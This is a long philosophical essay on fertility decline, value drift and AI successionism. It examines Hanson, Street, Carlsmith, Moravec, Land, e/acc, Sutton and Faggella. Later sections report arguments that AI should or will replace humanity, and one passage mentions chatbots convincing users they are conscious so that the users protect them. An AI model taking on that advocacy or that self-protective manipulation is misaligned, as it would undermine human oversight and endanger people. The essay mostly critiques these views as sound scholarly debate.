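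*Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?* (Kearney and Levine, 2025) reports fertility below replacement in nearly all OECD countries, a group of mostly rich nations. Japan, Canada, Greece and Italy have been below 1.5 children per woman for some time, and South Korea, Singapore and China are at or below one. At one child per woman, each generation is slightly less than half the size of the one before. Without immigration, the third generation of descendants would be about 11% of the size of the original generation.

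Whether falling fertility is evidence of drifting values depends on its cause. Kearney and Levine's explanation fits Hanson's view. They think parenthood has become less central to adult life as norms about work, parenting, gender and leisure have changed and people have found more to do with their time. Fernández-Villaverde (2026), in *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, puts more weight on costs, because modern life makes it cheap to have no children and expensive to have a third. He also finds that many rich people and countries now have higher fertility than many poor ones. If cost is the main cause, people may value having children as much as their grandparents did.

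Claudia Goldin (2025), in *The Downside of Fertility*, links the fall in birth rates from the 1970s to the early 2000s to women's greater autonomy. Men generally gain more from traditional arrangements, and women often gain more from abandoning them. When women who want careers doubt that men will give up those traditions, some have no children and others wait until it is too late. On this account, low fertility comes partly from women's autonomy, which many people value highly, and partly from men's failure to adapt to it. Birth rates might then recover without a return to older values if men changed too.

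### Groups that keep growing

Some religious groups have resisted the trend. Hanson says that the Amish, a North American Christian community that limits its use of modern technology, and the Haredim, strictly observant Jews, have been doubling in number every twenty years. A group of one million that kept growing at that rate would pass one billion in two centuries and eight billion about sixty years later. Hanson compares them with the early Christians, who he says grew about as fast for three centuries and took over the Roman Empire.

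The comparison with Christianity is limited because Christianity won many converts, whereas the Amish and Haredim grow mainly by having children. Their future depends on whether those children stay and continue to have large families. The Hutterites also had large families, but their families later became smaller.

A simple model shows how much it matters whether people leave a strict group. Suppose couples in the group have six children each, couples in the rest of society have one, and those who leave adopt the habits of the rest. If nobody left, the group would triple every generation and soon make up nearly the whole population. If a tenth of its children left, the rest of society would eventually settle at about 12% of the total. If half left, it would settle at 60%, even though its members have too few children to replace themselves. If more than two thirds left, the strict group would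 shrink.

Hanson's doubling figure already accounts for people who leave, so departures have not yet stopped these groups from growing. But the temptation to leave may change as the groups grow. One of his readers objected that such groups depend on a surrounding society that they don't maintain and couldn't rebuild. The Amish, for example, are pacifists in a country with a large army. A way of life that succeeds when few people follow it may do much worse when most people do, just as Hawks do well only while there are enough Doves.

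Hanson doesn't expect these groups' victory to solve the problem. He thinks they would build a rich, peaceful world culture with its own activists, and that this culture would drift too. In October 2026 he wrote that civilisations may keep falling and rising indefinitely unless people find ways to drive adaptation "besides mass death and fragmentation".

All of this takes centuries, and other changes may matter more long before then. Another reader suggested that having fewer children could be adaptive if AI will soon do most human work. Nobody can rule this out, which makes it hard to call present fertility maladaptive with confidence.

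### What Hanson recommends

It would help, Hanson says in *Our Big Oops*, to divide the world into many small, insular groups with deep differences. But this would be hard to enforce and would greatly reduce innovation. More poverty, war and disease might also restore selection, though he acknowledges that the costs would be severe. In a later post, *Your conscience is not a moral oracle*, he says he can think of only three solutions, all of them hard to achieve:

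- letting capitalism run everything
- governing small groups by the prices in betting markets on how well each group will adapt
- governing a large group by market estimates of progress towards a goal that a collapsing civilisation could not reach, such as having a million people living in space.

The last two resemble the futarchy Hanson had already proposed. If traders thought a new school system would delay the day when a million people live in space, the government would reject it, however fair it seemed. People would have to rely more on market forecasts in moral questions and much less on their consciences. Hanson admits that the world is not ready for this.

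Hanson has also inspired a much smaller reform, which would give parents a share of the taxes their children later pay and let them sell that share immediately for cash. Yair Halberstadt (2026), in *Revisiting Hansonian Fertility Policy*, doubts that this would work as proposed, because it would replace state pensions, which older voters would defend, and because parents might feel ashamed to profit from their children. Halberstadt would instead have the government sell a share of each newborn's future taxes to a company and give the parents the money. Such a scheme tries to raise fertility without asking anyone to adopt the morality of a stricter group.

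### Three conclusions from the same evidence

One could conclude from Hanson's argument that maladaptive values will vanish, that people should change such values to preserve something they care about, or that adaptive values are better. The evidence supports these conclusions to very different degrees.

The claim that maladaptive values will vanish is partly true by definition, since values count as maladaptive if they make the groups that hold them die out. The substantive question is which present values do this. The fertility figures are fairly good evidence that a society will shrink if it keeps its present low birth rate and attracts few newcomers. They are much weaker evidence about when this will happen or who will take its place. A value can also outlive the families that hold it if other people's children keep adopting it.

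Advice to change in order to preserve something doesn't raise the is–ought problem in the same way, because it starts from what people already want. Hanson's slogan is "To Love Something, Mix It With Life". If members of a shrinking community love its music, they have a good reason to encourage larger families or welcome newcomers, so that someone will be there to play it. But the advice fails when what people love is the maladaptive value itself. A society that took away women's autonomy to raise its birth rate might last longer, but it would not have preserved that autonomy. One of Hanson's readers remarked that theocracies tend to have high fertility, but said he wouldn't want to live in one.

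A person may also reasonably keep a value that will die out. For example, an honest official in a government that promotes only people who take bribes may be certain that honesty will disappear from her department when she retires. This gives her no reason to think bribery is right, and the people she treats fairly in the meantime are better off. Similarly, two centuries of freedom would be worth having even if a stricter society came next.

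The conclusion that adaptive values are better has the least support, although Hanson accepts something close to it. In the post on conscience, he says that his usual standard for moral truth is "Darwinian adaptiveness", both genetic and cultural. He argues that feelings of conscience come from our genes, parents and teachers, so they are at most evidence that a moral view has passed a test of time. But slavery also passed that test, if the test is whether groups survive.

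Hanson doesn't keep to this standard himself. He calls it an "easy truth" that suffering tends to be bad, and he counts poverty, war and disease as severe harms even where they would make cultures more adaptive. If adaptiveness were all that mattered, they would be bad only when they made cultures less adaptive. He seems to care about suffering for its own sake, as most people do, and to want civilisation to last partly because its collapse would cause great suffering.

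Hanson also doesn't defend his loyalty to the people close to him by saying that it is adaptive, and few people would ask him to. In a passage that *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes, he describes how deeply he loves his culture's songs, stories and festivals, and how betrayed he has felt since he came to see that culture as broken. He writes that he can't remain loyal to its norms, but "I will stay loyal to my loved ones".

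## Whether the evolved origin of our values obliges us to accept new ones

Hanson distrusts his culture's norms because of how they arose, and he has used a similar point against people who fear the future. If our values came from genes and culture for reasons unconnected with moral insight, defending them against whatever replaces them can seem arbitrary. The conclusion is only that our values have no better claim than our descendants', not that the fittest values are the best, so the argument avoids Moore's naturalistic fallacy.

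### The argument from symmetry

Hanson makes his case mainly in the post *Most AI Fear Is Future Fear* (2023). He assumes that human values vary enormously between cultures, that cultures have changed greatly over the past hundred thousand years at rates that roughly follow technological and economic change, and that this change will probably speed up more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. He concludes that our descendants will soon have very different values from ours, even if nobody builds advanced AI.

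At fifty times the present rate, twenty years would bring as much change as a thousand years would now. People might live to see descendants who were more powerful than them and rejected much of what they valued. Hanson calls such descendants "unaligned", the usual word for AI systems whose goals conflict with ours. He sees three main differences between this future and one in which a single AI improves itself and takes over. In the AI takeover, the new power is made of metal and mathematics, change is much faster, and a single AI is less likely than a whole society to respect the property of obsolete humans. He doubts that being made of metal and mathematics matters much.

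In a later post, *AI is Acceleration*, Hanson adds that descendants have always changed their values, even when their ancestors disapproved, and have eventually won most conflicts with those ancestors. Ancestors usually made great sacrifices for their descendants anyway. Ending this pattern would take unprecedented power over the people and machines that come after us.

Hanson mainly wants to show that people blame AI for what they really dislike about the future. A duty to accept that future requires a longer argument:

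1. Selection and other causes unconnected with moral truth gave us our values.
2. Our ancestors would have disliked many of these values, but they had no right to prevent us from holding them.
3. Our descendants will get their values in the same way and will endorse them as firmly as we endorse ours.
4. If two generations' values have the same kind of origin, and each generation endorses its own, neither has standing to object to the other's.
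5. So we have no standing to object to the values that selection produces next.

Hanson also suggests that most people would have voted against most past changes if they had understood what was coming. If long-term change has been good overall, he says, this is partly because people did not foresee it. But anyone who calls past change good is judging it by present values, and by that standard even random change would look like progress.

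A hypothetical society has views on 100 yes-or-no moral questions and reverses ten of them, chosen at random, every century. On average, its members agree with the people of one century ago on 90 questions, two centuries ago on 82, and three centuries ago on about 76. Looking back, they see steady progress towards what they consider the right answers. But their agreement with their descendants will fall at the same rate, so if they could look ahead they would see a steady decline. Our approval of how values have changed so far is therefore little reason to expect that we would approve of what comes next.

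### Whether human values have a stable core

Hanson's opponents doubt that human values change as much as he says. In an exchange recounted in Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the AI researcher Katja Grace suggested to Hanson that people's instrumental values (what they want as a means to something else) change a lot, while core values such as experiencing happiness change much less. She thought AI might have any values at all, but humans might be more limited because they are a particular kind of animal. Hanson replied that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do, and that anthropology shows how varied human values can be.

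Most people who answered Hanson's questions online worried more about unaligned AI than about unaligned humans. They assumed that future humans would share more of their values, but Hanson says they couldn't really explain why. Part of the explanation is Grace's point that people in every culture feel pain, grow up depending on others and need friends. But these shared experiences will help keep our descendants' values close to ours only while they stay biologically similar to us, and selection or technology could change that.

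### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Premise 1 is that our values have causes unconnected with moral truth. The best-known argument from this premise to a sceptical conclusion is in Street's (2006) *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. She argues against realism, the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks about them. She assumes that selection has strongly influenced what people value, and asks how this influence relates to the independent truths that realists believe in.

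A realist could say that selection pushed our values in directions that had nothing to do with the truth about value. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course. We might have arrived at the truth, but only by a remarkable coincidence.

The alternative is that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise what was really valuable. Street thinks this is a poor scientific explanation of our values. Parents who felt that they ought to look after their children raised more of them. This explains why the feeling spread without assuming an independent truth about parental duty.

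Arguments of this kind are called evolutionary debunking arguments. They rest on the idea that a belief loses support if selection would have produced it whether or not it was true. However, Street doesn't conclude that nothing matters. According to Street's abstract, antirealist theories let us reconcile what we know about value with the many nonrational causes of our judgements. If a thing's value depends on the attitudes of those who value it, there is no independent truth that selection could have caused us to miss.

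Some realists argue that selection favoured true moral beliefs. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to this view fail, so it is less implausible than most people have assumed. It would be easiest to defend if moral facts were about something that affected our ancestors' success, such as which rules let people live together peacefully.

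Other realists look for a third fact that explains why evolved beliefs match moral truths without either causing the other. The philosopher David Enoch suggests that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection gave us values that tend to promote survival, so if he is right, many of those values are roughly correct. Critics object that this assumes survival is good, a belief selection would have given us whether or not it was true. Enoch's defenders can answer that we also have to trust our eyes when we check whether they are reliable.

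Pain is probably the realist's best example. Animals that disliked injury survived more often, but agony seems obviously bad to anyone in it, whatever its evolutionary function. This is why Street discusses pain at length. Realists such as Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit can accept that the badness of pain depends on how it feels, provided they deny that it depends on what anyone believes about it.

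Another reply is that people can reason about morality as well as feel things. *A Normative Approach to Moral Realism* argues that Street fails to rule out a rational basis for moral truth. Humans learned calculus by using abilities that evolved for other purposes. Similarly, they may have reasoned their way from caring about relatives to caring about strangers, a concern that is hard to explain as a direct result of selection.

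These replies don't show that realism is true, but they limit what debunking can achieve. Debunking works best against particular beliefs that selection explains well and that have little else to support them, such as the belief that our own group matters more than others. It also requires evidence that selection produced the belief. Without that evidence, we could claim that optimism about humanity's future evolved because optimists had more children, or that pessimism evolved because pessimists took better care of their families, and neither claim would debunk anything.

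### Why debunking our values does not support new ones

Even if Street is right about realism, that gives the symmetry argument very little support. If value is independent of minds and selection doesn't track it, we have little reason to trust our values. But we have just as little reason to trust our descendants' values, since by premise 3 they have the same kind of origin. A hiker who learns that her compass is faulty has no reason to trust another from the same factory. She should look for other evidence and avoid irreversible steps until she finds it. Our descendants' values would deserve more trust if better reasoning had produced them, but then the grounds for trust would be the reasoning, not the fact that selection favoured them.

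If value depends on the valuer, as Street believes, neither our values nor our descendants' are better from a neutral point of view. That doesn't require anyone to give way. A woman who cares about preventing pain has a reason to prevent a future full of it, even if its inhabitants would approve of the pain. Their approval gives her a reason to want that future, as it does them, only if she cares about satisfying their preferences, and even then she may care more about preventing the pain. Similarly, one of Hanson's readers accepted that his values were an accident of his biology, time and place, but still intended to apply them to distant futures.

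If nothing has value, nobody is obliged either to resist the next set of values or to accept it. The conclusion that we lack standing to object would then mean only that nobody has moral standing to do anything.

Premise 4 is itself a moral principle about fairness between generations. Our sense of fairness probably evolved too, through dealings between partners who could help or harm each other. If an evolved origin disqualifies a value, it also disqualifies this principle. If it doesn't, the evolved origin of our objections to cruelty is no reason to give them up.

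### Why evolution has no wishes to obey

Hanson sometimes writes as if natural selection had preferences. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he says that natural selection "does not approve" of people who favour their own generation over later ones, and that fighting our descendants because they seem strange would be "a huge evolutionary mistake". He counts AI systems as literal descendants because he uses "genes" to mean anything that codes for behaviour, including culture. By this definition, an AI that inherits our laughter, art and laws has inherited some of our genes.

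The word "mistake" makes sense here only if we are trying to spread our genes, whether "genes" has Hanson's broad meaning or the usual one. In two essays from 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for warning that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, had explained why we don't have to try to spread them.

Yudkowsky's *An Alien God* argues that evolution has no mind and no single direction. Foxes become better at catching rabbits while rabbits become better at escaping, which would be a strange plan for a single designer. Each breeding population evolves separately, as some of its genes get copied more often than others. Old elephants starve when their last set of teeth falls out. A human could argue that they should die painlessly instead, since this wouldn't reduce their number of offspring, but as Yudkowsky says, "There's no one to argue with." For the same reason, evolution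 cannot disapprove if we favour our own generation.

His other essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, explains the origin of the mismatch Bostrom described between people's desires and what increases fitness. No human had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century. Long before that, selection had attached pleasure to things that usually went together with reproduction, such as sugar, sex and status. Once our ancestors could plan, they planned how to get more of these things. The result is "a thousand shards of desire". Someone who loves Bach wants to hear the music and wouldn't accept extra grandchildren as a substitute, even if a taste for music once helped people have them.

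Yudkowsky admits that evolution also gave us the tastes that make its single criterion seem dull, and answers, "So what?" That answer is a little too quick, because the origin of an attitude sometimes does matter. If a man discovers that a hypnotist made him distrust a colleague, he should probably stop, since he thought his distrust was based on something the colleague had done. But a mother's love for her child isn't based on a theory about where love comes from. She can learn the evolutionary explanation and go on loving the child without making a mistake.

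The philosopher Agnes Callard makes a related distinction between desires and purposes in a conversation with Hanson on the podcast Minds Almost Meeting. She agrees that people can inherit desires and inclinations through evolution. But she uses "purpose" to mean the good that an action aims to achieve, and she doesn't see how anyone could inherit that.

Hanson argues that we still have to decide which causes of our values to embrace. In *Which Of Your Origins Are You?*, he describes two extremes. A person could endorse every accident that influenced their values, or could see themselves as a product of selection and reject as an error anything that won't help their descendants win. He finds the first hard to accept and can't find a principled position between them, so he leans towards the second.

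A reader of that post raised an objection like the earlier one about a million mindless frogs. The reader expected Hanson to prefer a few intelligent descendants confined to Earth over mouse-like descendants that friendly aliens had spread across the galaxy, even though the mouse-like ones would be more successful in evolutionary terms.

People can keep some of the values they inherit and give up others, even if there is no sharp line between the two. A man may give up his family's prejudices, because they rest on false beliefs and hurt people, but keep its love of singing. He uses some of his values to correct others, though he has no formula that settles every case.

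### How far we may shape later values

The symmetry argument still has some appeal, because most of us are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't manage to fix our values in place. Carlsmith examines this feeling in *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, a series of ten essays published from 2024. He finds parts of Hanson's case implausible but thinks it points to a real discomfort about controlling the future.

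In the essay that answers Hanson directly, Carlsmith argues that being glad is a bad test, because almost anyone is glad that the process that created them didn't create someone with different values instead. If we accidentally created beings who wanted to maximise suffering, they too would be glad that we hadn't interfered.

Carlsmith suggests asking whether the Greeks, after full reflection, would be glad that they didn't make our values more Greek. Aristotle defended slavery. If he would have changed his mind after hearing the arguments against it, then preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards, and our values are partly an improvement he could have recognised. But Hanson denies that reasoning had much to do with how values changed. If the Greeks would still be horrified after understanding everything, then following their example means letting a future develop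 that would horrify us in the same way, and Carlsmith asks why that would be good.

Wanting to avoid such a future doesn't settle what people may do about it. Carlsmith discusses a warning from C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, which imagines a generation powerful enough to decide the values of everyone who comes later. Lewis calls its rulers "conditioners". He compares a teacher who passes on a morality that binds both teacher and pupil to an old bird teaching young ones to fly, and the conditioners to poultry-keepers, who shape their birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. Lewis thought only belief in an objective morality could prevent this power from being tyranny.

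Carlsmith replies that Lewis confuses changing a person with changing who will exist. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who cares only about making paperclips. You divert it to another button, which creates Bob, who loves joy and beauty. You haven't altered Alice's brain, because she never existed. Bob is glad to exist. Even if you knew what he would choose, he is as free as anyone else, because his choices come from his own reasoning and desires, as they would if chance had created him.

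This distinction permits a good deal of influence over later generations, but it doesn't justify every kind. A young child already exists and has no settled values to consult, so parents can't avoid shaping the child somewhat. Carlsmith also says that the distinction doesn't justify training AI systems to have particular values. If a system already has preferences, further training may be more like altering Alice than creating Bob.

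Once beings with different values exist, there are also limits on how we may oppose them. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith imagines a group of kind, law-abiding humans whose hobby is making paperclips. Because they work hard and cooperate well, they gradually and legally become the most powerful group. They leave everyone else safe, with plenty of resources, but will use most of the universe for paperclips. Carlsmith would consider this a catastrophic waste, but he thinks it is very different from an invasion and doesn't justify the same violence in response. People could compete with the paperclip makers for unclaimed resources, but not attack them or take what they own. He also thinks that AI systems whose interests matter morally should plausibly have a say in the future of a society they already share with us, since excluding everyone with different values would exclude many humans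 too.

Carlsmith's example shows the mistake in premise 4. Tolerance limits what we may do to people whose values we reject, but it doesn't require us to stop rejecting those values. A liberal can think that her neighbour is wasting his life and try to persuade him to change, while still defending his right to live as he likes. We can likewise object to a possible future, and try to bring about a better one, without claiming a right to use any means.

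### Wiser descendants

Suppose our descendants know much more than we do, have considered every argument we can think of, and see some of our deepest convictions as we see Aristotle's defence of slavery. We should take their disagreement very seriously. If value is independent of minds, they are more likely than we are to know what is valuable. Even if it depends on the valuer, they may understand better than we do what our own values imply.

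However, this case supports deferring to wisdom, which is different from selection. Two societies might both abandon the idea that people should keep promises to the dead. In one, people argue about it for a century, and those who defended such promises come to see that they had relied on a false belief about the afterlife. In the other, nobody changes their mind, but families that honour the promises give away their land and die out. Both societies end with the same view, but only the first gives us much reason to think it is correct.

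It might be hard to tell which kind of change we were seeing, particularly if the new values were very persuasive. It would help if our descendants could explain where we had gone wrong in terms we could follow, and if people who heard the arguments on both sides tended to agree with our descendants.

### Descendants who feel nothing

Suppose our descendants have no experiences, like the systems in Bostrom's society of unconscious machines, but still pursue goals, defend them in debate and resist attempts to change them. If that counts as endorsing their values, then under premise 4 we may not object to their replacing us.

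In *AI is Acceleration*, Hanson grants that there has always been some risk that changes to our bodies and surroundings would make us stop being conscious, and that the risk grows as technology changes us more. We know very little about which physical systems are conscious. But a small risk that people have always run is no reason to accept a much larger one, especially if we can learn more before we take it.

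Most views about value give us grounds to object to a future of unconscious machines. If conscious experience is good in itself, its absence would be an immense loss even if no machine recognised it. If value instead depends on what the valuer cares about, we still have reason to object, because nearly all of us care that someone will be there to enjoy the future. The machines' endorsement can't make up for the loss, because they experience neither gain nor loss.

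Carlsmith is more cautious about how we should treat such beings if they already exist. He is unusually open to tolerating sophisticated agents that aren't conscious, partly because he doubts that so much should depend morally on our present concept of consciousness. Aliens with a slightly different concept might look at human brains and decide that we didn't qualify. This is a good reason not to attack a peaceful society of machines just because we think they feel nothing, but it doesn't justify letting them replace everyone who certainly does feel something.

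## The case for accepting AI as humanity's evolutionary successor

Successionism is the view that AI should, or may rightly, take humanity's place. Some of its supporters appeal to the direction of evolution or the laws of physics, and others expect AI to be wiser or happier than people. The difference matters if the successor turns out to be neither wise nor happy, because the appeal to evolution or physics would still support it for having won.

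### Moravec's mind children

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that genes were no longer the only means of inheritance, because people pass on so much through culture. He thought culture would stop depending on human brains once machines could maintain and improve themselves. Moravec expected people to benefit from the machines' work for a time and then fade away like elderly parents. He called this replacement a genetic takeover, after the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's theory that life began as clay crystals, which came to use carbon-based molecules and were eventually replaced by them.

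Moravec didn't see this as a defeat. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025) quotes him as saying that he is less alarmed than many because the machines will be "ourselves in more potent form". *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity*, by the journalist Webb Wright (2026), quotes a 1987 essay in which Moravec predicts machines "in whom we can take pride when they refer to themselves as our descendants". He also thought people could escape death by transferring their minds to machines.

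The comparison with clay overlooks that clay crystals, unlike humans, feel nothing, so nobody lost anything if molecules displaced them. The comparison with children is more persuasive, since most parents hope their children will outlive them. But parents usually hope so because they love their children and want them to have good lives. Whether we have similar reasons to care about a machine depends on what the machine is like, not just on its descent from us.

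### Land on what selection has built

The philosopher Nick Land argues in "Hell-Baked", a 2015 blog post, that every complex trait of living things exists because selection killed off the alternatives on an enormous scale. He concludes that "everything of value has been built in Hell", and he expects a humane society to decay if it suspends this process.

Even if selection were the only source of value, much of what it produces could still be bad. Knowing that selection produced our abilities also doesn't tell us how to get more good things now. For example, selection produced our brains, but people used them to develop vaccines instead of letting disease kill everyone who lacked resistance.

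In an earlier post, Land argued that an intelligence devoted to improving itself will outcompete one with any other goal, so competition would leave only minds that want more intelligence. He asked his readers whether they really wanted to fight this. But Christiano's patient altruist could improve herself first and pursue her other aims later, which is a reason to doubt the forecast. Readers who accept the forecast could still want to fight this future, because a bad outcome may be worth delaying even if nobody can prevent it.

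### The appeal to thermodynamics

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that advocates developing AI as fast as possible. The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded it in 2022 under the name Beff Jezos. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), he describes it as a "meta-religion" based on faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems, and says it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

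Verdon's argument, in a passage that Kulveit quotes from his notes on the movement's principles, runs roughly as follows:

1. Matter that receives a flow of energy tends to rearrange itself so that it captures energy and uses it to preserve and copy its own arrangement. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation.
2. So the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy, meaning energy that can do work, and turns more of it into entropy.
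3. So people should help this process along instead of slowing it down.

Verdon bases the second step on a result in statistical physics that compares the probability of a process with the probability of its exact reverse:

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(σ/k)

Here σ is the entropy that the process produces and k is Boltzmann's constant. A burning match gives off about 1,000 joules. At room temperature, σ/k is about 2.4 × 10^23, which is why nobody sees smoke and ash turn back into a match. But the formula doesn't give the probability that anyone will strike the match. Judging whether a future full of burnt matches is more likely than one full of unburnt ones requires knowing how each might come about. England's hypothesis is meant to fill part of this gap for certain systems, but it isn't a law that the future with the most dissipation is the most likely.

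The moral step would fail even if the physics were right. A one-kilowatt computer turns as much electricity into heat as a one-kilowatt heater, and it produces the same entropy whether it is designing medicines, printing random numbers or simulating a mind in agony. If dissipating energy made a process worth helping, wildfires and arson would deserve help too. Human civilisation would hardly matter, because the Sun gives off as much energy in one second as humanity uses in about 600,000 years.

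Verdon could answer that he means energy captured by matter that has adapted to capture it. That excludes the Sun and the wildfire but not Carlsmith's galaxy-burning locusts, which would capture more energy than any civilisation that took time to enjoy itself. He could exclude the locusts by requiring the energy to support conscious or happy lives. But then consciousness and happiness would make the future good, and the thermodynamics would no longer support the conclusion.

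### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by trial, error and reward), says much less about physics. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession is inevitable in four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people don't agree about how to run the world.
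2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Step 1 is true today, but the argument requires it to stay true until AI is in charge. The argument also overstates how much agreement people would need. Countries limited CFCs despite disagreeing about almost everything else. Events in September 2026 gave some support to both sides. Wright reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the leading AI companies to slow down, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly endorsed the idea. President Trump called it a "SICK conspiracy" that would benefit China.

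Steps 2 and 3 look stronger. Chess programs didn't stop improving when they reached the level of the best humans, and there is no obvious reason why other AI should. The argument requires only that people can build superintelligence, not that they understand it. But Sutton also says that we are moving from an age of replication, in which parents make intelligent children without knowing how intelligence works, to an age of design, in which we understand it. Present AI systems fit this description badly, because developers train them and understand little of what goes on inside.

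The best evidence for step 4 is humanity's power over other animals. Among people, though, intelligence and power are only loosely related. The physicists who built the atomic bomb didn't decide where to drop it. A much larger gap in intelligence would probably matter more, but a system can manage enormous resources for someone else, like the security guard in Carlsmith's example. Step 4 therefore leads to succession only if people fail to build superintelligent systems that serve them, or choose not to.

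If each step were 90% likely given the ones before it, the conclusion would be about 66% likely, which is very serious but well short of inevitable. Sutton also counts a future run by "AI-enabled, augmented humans" as succession, so someone who expects people to improve their own minds can accept his forecast without expecting humanity to disappear.

### From the forecast to the welcome

Sutton doesn't claim that the forecast makes succession good. He told Patel that good and bad outcomes are both possible, and then encouraged people to think positively about it. To get from the four steps to the welcome, one needs a further premise, such as:

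5. It is good for the most intelligent beings to hold power.

Sutton has come close to saying this. According to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he once asked why AI shouldn't be more powerful than people if it becomes smarter. Google co-founder Larry Page combined the forecast with an endorsement in 2015, when he argued at Musk's birthday party that digital life was the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* takes the phrase from a book by the physicist Max Tegmark. But a natural step isn't necessarily desirable, since death from smallpox was once natural too.

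Patel's counterexample to premise 5 was a future generation of Nazis. They would be human, and they might be more capable than us, but we would still be alarmed at handing them power. Intelligence can serve cruel aims as well as kind ones. A defender could reply that sufficiently intelligent beings will also be good, but that is a separate claim, and it faces the difficulties Hendrycks raised about whether moral truths exist and whether AI would act on them.

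Sutton gave other reasons to view succession positively. One is that it would be a great scientific success, because people have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years. Another is that designed beings are the fourth great stage in the universe's history, after stars, planets and life. But a major transition, such as the last stars burning out, isn't necessarily an improvement.

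He also thinks the world is "pretty bad" now, which makes him open to change. Patel answered that a Russian unhappy with the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of change the Bolsheviks wanted before joining them.

Finally, Sutton appeals to modesty. He thinks it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the way one wants, since other people want something else and this will lead to conflict. This resembles the argument that we have no standing to object to our descendants' values. But building a superintelligence also imposes a future on everyone, including people who don't want it. If modesty is a reason not to steer the whole future, it applies at least as much to the few researchers whose work could end human control.

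Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil use inevitability as a reason to hurry. In an essay that Kulveit quotes, they argue that the only real choice is whether to hasten the AI revolution or wait for others to start it. Their argument works only if the date doesn't matter or earlier is better. An early start could save many lives if AI can bring forward cures for fatal diseases, but if nobody yet knows how to make a successor kind or conscious, ten more years of research could affect everything that happens afterwards.

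### Faggella's worthy successor

Dan Faggella, who runs an AI market research company, thinks the purpose of advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future of life in their place. His two main conditions are that it be conscious and that it keep developing new powers and forms of its own, which he calls autopoiesis. In *Richard Sutton*, an episode of his podcast, he says the series covers "preferable and non-preferable futures".

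At a symposium he organised in New York in September 2025, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it. If AI can carry the flame further, and have experiences better than any of ours, he asked, shouldn't we let it? By this standard, Bostrom's society of unconscious machines would be a catastrophe, however successful it was.

The conditions make Faggella's view much more plausible than Verdon's, but they are hard to apply because nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in machines. A system trained on human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has any. The conditions also seem to leave out kindness. Carlsmith's locusts might well be conscious, and they would keep inventing better ways to spread. If consciousness and growing power are enough, such locusts would be worthy successors even if they made each other miserable.

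Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) considers several traits that might make AI successors acceptable, including consciousness, individuality and art. An essay from Forethought argues for handing decisions to AI systems because they are likely to be more virtuous than people and better at making difficult choices quickly. The systems it proposes would consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. It argues that such a handover would be better than both permanent human control and "whatever haphazard mix of humans and AIs emerges naturally".

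The case for welcoming AI successors on their merits doesn't depend on selection. It recommends the same thing as accepting whatever selection produces only when the better system happens to win. Suppose two AI systems are competing for influence, and the kinder and happier one is losing. Someone who welcomes successors on their merits has a reason to help it, while someone who accepts whatever selection produces has a reason to let it lose.

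A case based on merit also supports creating new minds much more strongly than it supports replacing old ones. Suppose future AI systems would be so happy that giving them the Sun's energy would maximise total happiness. Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so the AI systems could leave Earth's share to humanity and lose almost nothing. A utilitarian might still object to that loss, but it is tiny compared with the harm of killing eight billion people, and most people don't think a large enough gain in happiness would justify the killing anyway.

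### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, asks why successionism appeals to people, rather than whether it is true. Many AI developers know the arguments that their work is dangerous, yet nearly everyone wants to see themselves as good. People also grieve at the thought of becoming obsolete, fear extinction and want to be on the winning side of history. Two centuries of experience have taught them that technology makes life better. Believing that replacement by AI is noble and inevitable relieves all these tensions.

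Kulveit expects cultural evolution to produce the belief that AI should succeed humanity by recombining older ideas. Disgust at human cruelty makes our disappearance seem less sad. People can extend arguments against racism and the mistreatment of animals to treat loyalty to humans as another prejudice. AI systems may also spread the belief, since a chatbot that convinces its users it is conscious can get them to protect it.

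This argument concerns selection among ideas, and gives another example of something that spreads without being good. It doesn't refute successionism, because a comforting belief can be true. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that it is bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about the fear of AI. A later comment on *The Memetics of AI Successionism* summarises his complaint as one about escalating "memetic warfare". Kulveit accepted that he should have used several ideologies as examples.

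He gives some direct arguments in an appendix. The most useful is that successionists often defend the modest claim that some kind of succession might one day be desirable, then proceed as if they had defended the much stronger claim that the kinds likely to happen by default are good. He thinks humanity could become far wiser, individually and collectively, before deciding whether to hand over anything. Choosing to hand over power after such reflection would be very different from losing it in a race.

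### A dispute about the name

In May 2026 Sigal Samuel's Vox article about Faggella's symposium brought the subject to a wider audience. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the symposium. Brad Carson, a former congressman, told the audience that AI could remain a tool for human flourishing, and Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. One researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that he was content for humans to die out, because AI systems had learned from human writing and would carry on the human spirit.

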